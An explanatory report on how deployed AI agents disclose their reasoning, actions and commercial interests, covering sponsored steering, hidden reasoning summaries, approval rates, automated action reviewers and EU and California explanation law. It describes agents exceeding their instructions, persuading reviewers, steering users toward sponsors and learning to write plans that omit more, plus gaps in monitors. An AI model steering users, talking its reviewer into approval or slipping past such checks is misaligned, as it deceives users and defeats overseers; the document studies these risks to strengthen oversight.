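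Paid content can reach an agent through the tools it calls. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, looked for ads on public servers that offer such tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. They found evidence of ads on only 0.57% of 101,363 open servers. But just 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they examined carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid where they led. Even if the server labels an ad properly, the user sees the label only if the model passes it on.

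### Reasons and interests

An agent can reveal why it chose something ("these tickets are refundable and close to the entrance") or who benefits from the choice ("we earn 15% on these tickets"). When a sponsor has determined which tickets the agent considered, the reason it gives may still be true, and may even be what decided its choice among them.

Knowing about a commission should make the teacher more suspicious, but it doesn't help them check the recommendation. A comparison with other sellers' tickets would make checking easier, so disclosing an interest is most useful alongside something the user can check.

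Disclosure can also be used to persuade. When a sponsored model writes the explanation, a longer explanation gives it more room to sell, and an assistant can turn the disclosure into a recommendation, as some of the book assistants did. *TourMart* (2026), a study of commissions in AI travel agents, makes a similar point about the short disclosure banners under chatbot messages, which stay on the screen while the text above them keeps steering the reader.

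Disclosure should be more reliable when the persuading model doesn't control it. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that servers attach a standard record to each ad, listing the advertiser, the commercial relationship, the reason for showing the ad and the link's destination. The user's software could then display this record regardless of what the model wrote. The server would still have to fill in the record honestly, although the software could compare it with the links.

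*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) recommends labeling answers whose sources have a commercial connection. It warns that too many labels can backfire, and suggests adding a note that a commercial connection doesn't make an answer wrong. The note is fair, but it also gives readers a reason to ignore the label.

The experiments suggest that disclosure is at best a partial remedy. DISARM worked well with perfect information about the chatbot's plans, which no user will have. The "Sponsored" labels were realistic, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

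### A duty of loyalty

The alternative is to restrict what the company may do instead of relying on the user to resist it. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose a legal duty of loyalty for companies that develop and deploy consumer agents, similar to what a lawyer owes a client. They argue that disclosure helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and another option to switch to. An agent's user may never see the options the agent rejected.

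The proposed duty has four parts. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence an agent, such as referral fees. They could not let the agent steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They would need users' consent to use data from the agent's work for anything other than the task, and would have to ask users before certain high-stakes actions. The duty would cover only what the user had delegated, and would start in fields such as health care and finance, which already have similar duties.

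No such duty applies to conversational AI today, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026). The paper proposes requiring an agent with a conflict of interest to disclose it, eliminate it or refuse the job. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) says that a company could breach the principle of loyalty by giving an agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's.

A serious objection is that agents may need sponsors to stay free or cheap. Language models are expensive to run, and many people would accept some promotion to avoid paying, as they do with search engines. A strict duty could take that choice away. It could also be hard to apply, because a court would have to decide what was in the user's interest.

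The book experiment shows why the exact wording of the duty matters. The sponsored books were about as suitable as the others and people valued them about as much, so it would be hard to prove that the steering materially harmed anyone. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) takes a stricter view, in which a conflict of interest breaches the duty whether or not it causes harm, so the persuasive assistants would still be disloyal.

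The stricter rule would probably be easier to enforce, because an inspector with access to the agent's instructions could see whether the sponsor had any say in them. Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough, because users can't see the steering and each loses little. Sales figures don't reveal it either. *TourMart* points out that a booking can result from a better match or from a successful push toward a higher commission. In Li's headphone example, even the full conversation doesn't show whether the user lost out.

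A strict rule could still allow advertising. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit which found that ChatGPT shows ads below its answers, separate from the generated text. A company could earn money this way while keeping sponsors out of the advice. Li's test suggests that the company would also have to keep sponsors from influencing the agent's questions, because a recommender that knew nothing about the sponsor still favored its product.

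## What deployed agents disclose and how people use it

Many of the experiments described so far gave people a model's full reasoning trace, but the leading AI companies no longer show it to their customers. Their agents display some record of their actions and, at most, a summary of their reasoning. The table compares several products, using mainly company documentation. The entries for ChatGPT agent and Gemini also rely on *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents by Staufer, Feng and colleagues.

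| Product | Reasoning | Plans, actions and approvals | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models for developers | Summary on request | Can write short updates between steps | November 2026 |
| OpenAI's coding agent Codex | At most a summary | Proposes a plan; asks before exceeding its permissions, or sends the request to another AI | 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent | At most a summary | Narrates its steps; asks before consequential actions; lets the user take over the browser | December 2025 |
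| Anthropic's models for developers | Nothing by default on newer models; summary on request | Can write short updates between steps | November 2026 |
| Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code | At most a summary | Can present a plan for approval; for most subscribers, an automated check replaces other approval requests by default | August 2026 |
| Google Gemini | Summary | Completes one set of actions, then waits for the user | December 2025 |
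| gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights | Full trace, unless the developer excludes it | Depends on the software around it | August 2025 |

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, a second model summarizes the reasoning, and no setting returns the original. If a developer asks the model to put its reasoning in the answer instead, the model may refuse. The newer models can also write one- or two-sentence progress updates for the person watching the agent. In one example, the agent has found why a login keeps failing and is about to edit a file to fix it. But the models write fewer updates during long chains of tool calls, when the user has the most to keep track of.

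A summary of a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily tell the reader anything useful. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model answers in six words that the capital of France is Paris. The summary of its reasoning is more than 70 words long and is mostly about keeping the answer brief.

Approval requests are also becoming rarer. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a policy that controls when Codex must stop and ask. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that until April 2026, users had to choose between frequent requests and giving the agent full access. Now they can have a second agent decide instead. If the second agent refuses, OpenAI instructs the first to find a safer method or ask the user. Anthropic made a similar check the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August.

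Anthropic's automated reviewer for Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the engineers removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When they left in both the explanations and the tools' results, the reviewer missed more cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. The test used only 52 real cases and didn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the results, so the explanations may not be the cause. Human reviewers, by contrast, usually read an agent's explanations before deciding.

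A reviewer like this probably wouldn't have helped the teacher with the aquarium tickets. It checks for dangerous or unauthorized actions, and the teacher had authorized the purchase. Neither the request nor the purchase command includes where the pupils live.

Sometimes the person using an agent doesn't control its limits. OpenAI's newer general agent, ChatGPT Work, lets a company's administrators decide which tools it can connect to and what actions it can take, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

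### How full traces gave way to summaries

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning trace and showed users a summary instead. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the trace for signs of misbehavior, so it would not train the trace to follow content rules or please users. That meant the trace might contain text that OpenAI didn't want users to see. The company also cited user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the trace.

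In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with public weights and reasoning traces that anyone could read in full. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month later, also returned its full reasoning. But the Claude 4 models, released that May, return summaries instead (AWS, *Differences in thinking across model versions*, 2026). Google replaced Gemini's full traces with summaries the same month.

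OpenAI made an exception for gpt-oss. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks services that host the model to return the full trace by default, but says OpenAI's own hosted models won't offer this for now. Hiding gpt-oss's trace would achieve little, because the model's weights are public and anyone can run it and read the trace.

Both companies now put much of their effort into preventing distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to collect reasoning from its models. Anthropic argues that models trained this way can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and adds that reasoning can contain private information. So on some newer models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can have a model read it again. This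 helps protect the reasoning if someone shares or leaks a transcript. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* is less specific, saying only that OpenAI shows reasoning in summarized form "for safety". Anthropic also offers to leave out even the summary so that the answer starts to appear sooner.

The distillation argument for hiding traces is plausible, because a competitor could learn from a trace how the model worked through a problem as well as the answer it reached. Hiding traces also protects the company's business, whether or not it helps users. The argument applies only to long, detailed reasoning, since a competitor would learn very little from a line such as "I used the price for state residents."

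Some developers object to losing the full text of the reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening his session logs to read the model's reasoning and finding only a 600-character encrypted signature. A user who sees text labelled "thinking" could easily take it for the original, though "not authentic" is a harsh description of what Anthropic openly calls a summary.

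Even the summaries can be missing. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers complain that the o3 model often returned no summary when they requested one. Someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied that this is expected under some conditions, particularly when the model has access to tools. Agents nearly always have tools, so the summaries were least reliable where users had the most actions to check. OpenAI had improved the system for its GPT-5 models and planned to do the same for o3.

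Both companies charge for the full length of the hidden reasoning, so customers pay for text they can't read. Customers also can't check whether the summary leaves out something important. The companies could check this and publish the results, for instance by measuring how often summaries omit an assumption that changed the answer.

### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer and colleagues' index covers 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 agents for business workflows, as of December 31, 2025. These are its main counts on what users can see and control:

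| What public information describes | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarized reasoning without a detailed record of tool use | 6 |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation with no documented way to stop it | 4 |

The first row probably overstates how many products show a full trace. The AI Agent Index lists *ChatGPT Agent* as having a visible chain of thought, but OpenAI doesn't reveal its models' raw reasoning, so users presumably saw a summary.

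The index also can't show how well these features work, because Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and didn't run tests. Only four companies sent substantive comments on their entries. For many of the business agents, the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone could monitor an individual run. An undocumented feature may still exist, but a customer comparing products would have the same difficulty finding out.

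The most autonomous agents tended to give users the fewest chances to step in. Four of the five browser agents asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as payments. Two of the five, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to redirect the agent between the request and the result. Six business products could start when an email arrived or a database changed, and run without anyone involved. Any display of what these products did has to reach a user who may not know that the agent ran.

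### What a high approval rate can mean

Anthropic has published more than its competitors about how people respond to approval requests. Its engineers first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through without reading.

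The other possibility is that nearly every request deserved approval. The share of requests that users refuse is

r = q × h + (1 − q) × f,

where q is the share that they ought to refuse, h is the share of those bad requests that they catch, and f is the share of good requests that they refuse by mistake. Suppose 3% of requests are bad and a careful user refuses exactly those. Then r is 3%. Now suppose 10% are bad, and a careless user catches 12% of them and refuses 2% of the good ones. Then r is 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.02, which is also 3%. Both users approve 97% of requests, but the second approves almost nine bad ones in every hundred.

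Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But this is only limited evidence of how they review commands, because plans appear less often and describe the work in terms that are easier to judge. Plans may also deserve rejection more often, since a user can dislike a plan that is safe.

The rise from 93% to 97% is puzzling. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had given some commands standing permission. If this mostly removed routine requests, the remaining requests should have been riskier, and users should have refused a larger share of them. Perhaps the agent improved or people paid less attention. The two figures also may not be comparable, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated them in the same way.

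The 97% approval rate also leaves out people who never see the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. If the people who switch prompts off are the least inclined to review commands, the rate comes from a comparatively careful group.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest measurements that could separate good agents from inattentive users:

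- Review time: whether people take longer over complicated actions, and whether they speed up while approving just as much.
- Disagreement: whether people object less often as they get tired or the work gets harder.
- Requests for evidence: whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise.
- Planted errors: whether people catch mistakes that someone has inserted on purpose.

The first three are easier to collect but harder to interpret. For example, an expert may approve a familiar command in a second because checking it takes no longer. Planted errors are the most informative because they measure h directly.

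In a test funded by Anthropic, a research company had 1,053 professional testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The result makes it hard to treat a 97% approval rate as evidence of careful review. Real users may be more careful than the testers, because a bad command couldn't damage the testers' own projects. The decline over a session might partly reflect who reached the fiftieth request, since people who click quickly get there sooner. The test didn't measure how often real agents make dangerous requests, so it can't be used to estimate how many of them users approve.

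Anthropic used these figures to justify a change to its own product. The developer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points out that the automated check still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the check resists malicious instructions hidden in outside content.

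### Approving each step or stepping in when needed

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". To catch an agent's mistakes, people need to know the task well, follow what the agent is doing and stay alert. Using the agent gives them less practice at the task, and the agent produces more text than they can follow. Repeated approval requests wear down their attention. The argument extends Bainbridge's point about automation to people who are both the agent's user and its supervisor.

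Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. A tired user approves a plan because it is short and reads smoothly. If the developer counts approvals as success and trains the next model on them, that model learns to write smoother plans that leave out more. Users then have less to object to and get even less practice at objecting. They present this loop as a risk and don't show that it is already happening in any product. Much of their evidence for declining skills comes from users' own reports and from studies of other kinds of AI use.

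The paper argues that people's adaptation to search engines does not show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent's user is expected to authorize actions during a long task. It also argues that better explanations would not solve the problem, because they rely on the same attention that agents wear down. Its proposals include asking users for their own decision before showing the agent's, having them review related actions in one batch, and giving them breaks and regular practice without AI.

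Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more optimistic account. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between one stop and the next. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for when they need to intervene.

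The rise in interruptions doesn't establish that oversight held up, because users can also stop an agent by refusing its requests, and people who approve everything automatically have given that up. If users refuse 3% of requests and a turn contains four, the chance of at least one refusal in a turn is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. New users who refuse requests at that rate and also interrupt in 5% of turns could therefore be stopping the agent more often than experienced users do.

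Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. Anthropic found that in 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, they do so to correct the agent or add information in about 3% of turns.

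Experience may not be the cause of the change, either. People who found the product untrustworthy may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. The product also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the shift may just be people finding the setting they wanted.

Anthropic's data on other companies' agents fit the pessimistic account better. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic's explanation, which is probably right, is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. But this means people supervise complex tasks less, even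 though more can go wrong in them.

The agent can make up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, the sort of decision users are best placed to make. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

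All of these figures come from one company's customers, and the most detailed ones come from programmers, who can run tests to check an agent's work. People who use an agent to buy tickets or summarize a legal document have no equivalent test. The data also include only the problems that users noticed. If an experienced user lets an agent run for 40 minutes without interrupting, the log looks the same whether the agent made no mistakes or the user missed one.

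Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the findings, because an agent that runs longer without supervision is a more valuable product. It uses them to argue against rules requiring people to approve every action. However, it publishes the limitations of its research in detail, and its data are still the best available on how people use agents.

Neither Anthropic nor Mitchell and colleagues want users to approve every command. Mitchell and colleagues propose saving people's attention for decisions that need it. They disagree with Anthropic about whether someone who has stopped checking each step will still notice when to intervene. A fair test would plant errors in long tasks and randomly divide both new and experienced users between approving each step and monitoring the run. To pass, experienced users who monitor would need to catch at least as many errors as experienced users who approve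 each step.

Running such a test on real work would have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring how carefully people review an agent's work is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. People who know they are being measured may also learn to look careful, for instance by leaving a request open for a minute before approving it.

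## What the law requires an explanation to contain

Companies choose most of what their agents display, but some laws entitle people to an explanation of an automated decision. These laws mainly protect people whom a system judges, such as loan applicants, and do much less for someone whose own agent makes a mistake. In a dispute over an Austrian phone contract, the EU's highest court set out how much an explanation must contain.

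### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Someone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated check by the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too great a risk. When CK asked why, the company gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

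An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't explained enough. The company disclosed nothing more, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had given her on each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

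The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which data the company had used, because otherwise she couldn't effectively contest the result. "Equal weighting" failed as an explanation because it gave too little detail. The explanation also had to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard.

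The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 50, where

S = 20 + 10i + 2y − 5m.

Here i is monthly income in thousands of euros, y is years at the current address and m is the number of missed payments. An applicant who earns €2,500 a month, has lived at the same address for three years and has missed one payment scores 46. The lender could send the formula, but it would be clearer to write that €400 more a month, two more years at the address or no missed payment would have led to approval. An applicant who had never missed a payment would then see at once that the lender's record was wrong.

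The ruling doesn't stop a company from adding the formula for people who want it. The Court objected only to technical detail that takes the place of an explanation.

### Trade secrets and true explanations

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The company must do the same with other people's data, such as the list of scores. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR.

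This arrangement gives the person an explanation short enough to use, while someone with the power to demand the files can check whether it is true. This makes sense because readers usually can't judge faithfulness themselves, but the process is slow, and few people would go through it over a €10 contract. The Court ruled more than five years after the first Austrian decision, and it left the dispute itself to the national court, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025).

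The ruling concerned a scoring formula, but its reasoning also fits agents that run on language models. A full reasoning trace resembles the step-by-step description that the Court rejected, so sending one to a refused applicant probably wouldn't be enough. A summary could be concise enough, but the words "actually applied" also require it to be faithful. A lender that asks a model to write a convincing justification after the refusal could fail that requirement.

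Lenders could instead rerun the agent with one fact changed. A single rerun would prove little because the agent's answers can vary. If the agent approved the applicant in 3 of 20 runs with the real income and in 17 of 20 with €400 more, the lender would have good evidence that income mattered. As in the hint experiments, the lender could still miss a factor that nobody thought to vary. An applicant would also have good reason to object to a decision that changed between identical runs.

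### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It distinguishes providers, which develop a system, from deployers, which use it in their work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the duties for "high-risk" systems, and National Law Review lists credit assessment among the affected uses. The table shows the duties most relevant to explanations.

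| Duty | What it requires | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain manipulation | No subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | In force since February 2, 2025 |
| Notice of AI | Systems that interact directly with people must let them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | In force since August 2, 2026 |
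| Right to an explanation | Deployers must explain the AI's role in certain decisions and the main elements of the decision | Not postponed, but its present effect is unclear |
| Information for deployers | Providers must supply instructions that help deployers interpret a high-risk system's output and understand its limits | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| Human oversight | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand, override and stop it, and to stay aware of automation bias | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
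| Notice of a high-risk system | Deployers must tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |

The postponed duties start on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Being aware of it may not help much, since few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. The July amendments also weakened a related training duty, so companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

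The AI Act's right to an explanation could fill a gap in the GDPR, whose own right requires a decision based solely on automated processing. According to RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the new right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system. A bank's applicant would therefore still have the right if an employee made the final decision. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* says people can't use the new right where EU law already provides one, and AlgoSoc expects the GDPR to continue to overshadow it. The consumer organization BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively. The Court used similar reasoning in CK's case.

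It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's Sozialministerium, gave August 2, 2026 as its start date. Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the postponement covers only three sections of the Act's third chapter. The right is in a different chapter, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

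The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new start date, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts their operators from everything in the Act except its bans, so a private bank using an existing system would not have to give an explanation under the Act. One could argue that the right to an explanation still applies, because it refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists. The first reading seems stronger because the exemption is broad. Until a court decides, a refused applicant would be wise to rely on the GDPR.

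### California's approach

California will have its own right to an explanation from January 1, 2027, when businesses must start complying with the state's rules on automated decision-making (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025).

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care. A business must give notice before using the technology. In many cases, it must also let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Afterward, people can request a plain-language account of the purpose, the logic and the outcome, including how the business used the system's output. The account must let them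 understand how the system processed their own information.

California and the EU both require an explanation that an ordinary person can follow, but they treat trade secrets differently. A Californian business may leave them out of its answer. Under the EU ruling, it would first have to show them to a court or regulator, but California's regulations on access don't require this. CK would have found it harder to overcome Dun & Bradstreet's objection under the Californian rule.

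A business that has used a system on the same person more than four times in a year may also describe the results in aggregate. If an algorithm assigns an employee's shifts every week, the employee might learn that availability usually mattered most, but not why they got no shifts in a particular week.

California is stricter about what counts as human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Someone who approves every recommendation without reading it doesn't meet this standard, so those decisions still count as automated. This will be difficult to enforce because a high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer was careless.

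### An agent that rejects a loan application

Suppose a bank's agent reads an application, checks the applicant's payment history and refuses the loan without human involvement. In the EU, the GDPR gives the applicant a right to an explanation, and its preamble mentions the automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a fully automated decision. The applicant can normally also demand human intervention and contest the decision. A suitable explanation might read, "We used your income, your address history and your payment record. Without the missed payment in March, we would have approved the loan."

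The answer is less certain if the agent only recommends a refusal and an employee makes the final decision. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An applicant could therefore use the GDPR if the employee nearly always follows the agent. If the employee weighs the case independently, the applicant may have to wait for the AI Act's right to an explanation to take full effect.

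California's new rules list loans among the decisions they cover, but the state's privacy law exempts personal information that companies handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That exemption covers much of the information banks hold. Federal credit law separately entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons for the refusal.

### An agent that books the wrong flight

Suppose a user asks an agent for a flight to San José, meaning the capital of Costa Rica, and the agent buys a ticket to San Jose, California. The user would like to know what went wrong, but none of these rights to an explanation clearly applies.

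The user could argue that the purchase had a legal effect under the GDPR because it created a contract. But the GDPR's preamble describes decisions that evaluate something about a person, and the agent was carrying out a request. The argument would be stronger if the agent had refused to book the flight because it judged that the user couldn't afford it.

Booking flights isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI adds nothing for a user who chose to use an agent, though it could help an airline employee whom the agent phones. The ban on manipulation might apply if the agent had deceived the user to earn a commission, but the ban requires significant harm, and an overpriced ticket would rarely amount to that. Sponsored recommendations like those in the book experiment would probably fall outside the ban for the same reason, which is one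 argument for a separate duty of loyalty.

California's list of significant decisions doesn't include travel either. It includes transmitting funds, but only when the decision provides or denies that service to someone, so paying an airline for the wrong ticket doesn't seem to fit.

The GDPR still entitles the user to a copy of their personal data. This could help if the agent had stored a note such as "usually travels within California". The user could also ask for the parts of the reasoning trace that concern them, but the company might claim that these are trade secrets. A regulator or court would then have to decide. Companies normally have a month to respond, so the user may not get an answer before the flight leaves.

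Singapore's official guidance deals with agents more directly, though it isn't binding and organizations can choose how to apply it. The framework recommends limits on what agents can do, and points at which a human must approve an action (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). Under the framework, users should at least know what actions the agent can take, what data it can access and what their own responsibilities are (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). In May 2026, the government added practices on subjects such as automation bias (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

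These basic disclosures wouldn't tell the user why the agent chose California. The approval step could prevent the mistake if the request named the country and the user read it. Telling users about their responsibilities could also make it easier for a company to blame them for approving the wrong ticket.

The loan applicant arguably should have stronger rights, because the applicant didn't choose the bank's agent and may lose the chance to buy a home, while the traveler chose an agent and can switch. But the traveler also can't see why the agent acted as it did, and switching is a poor remedy for someone who doesn't know whether the agent or the request was at fault. The Court's suggestion for credit scores would work well here too. Before paying, the agent could write, "I assumed you meant San Jose, California. If you meant Costa Rica, I would book a different flight."
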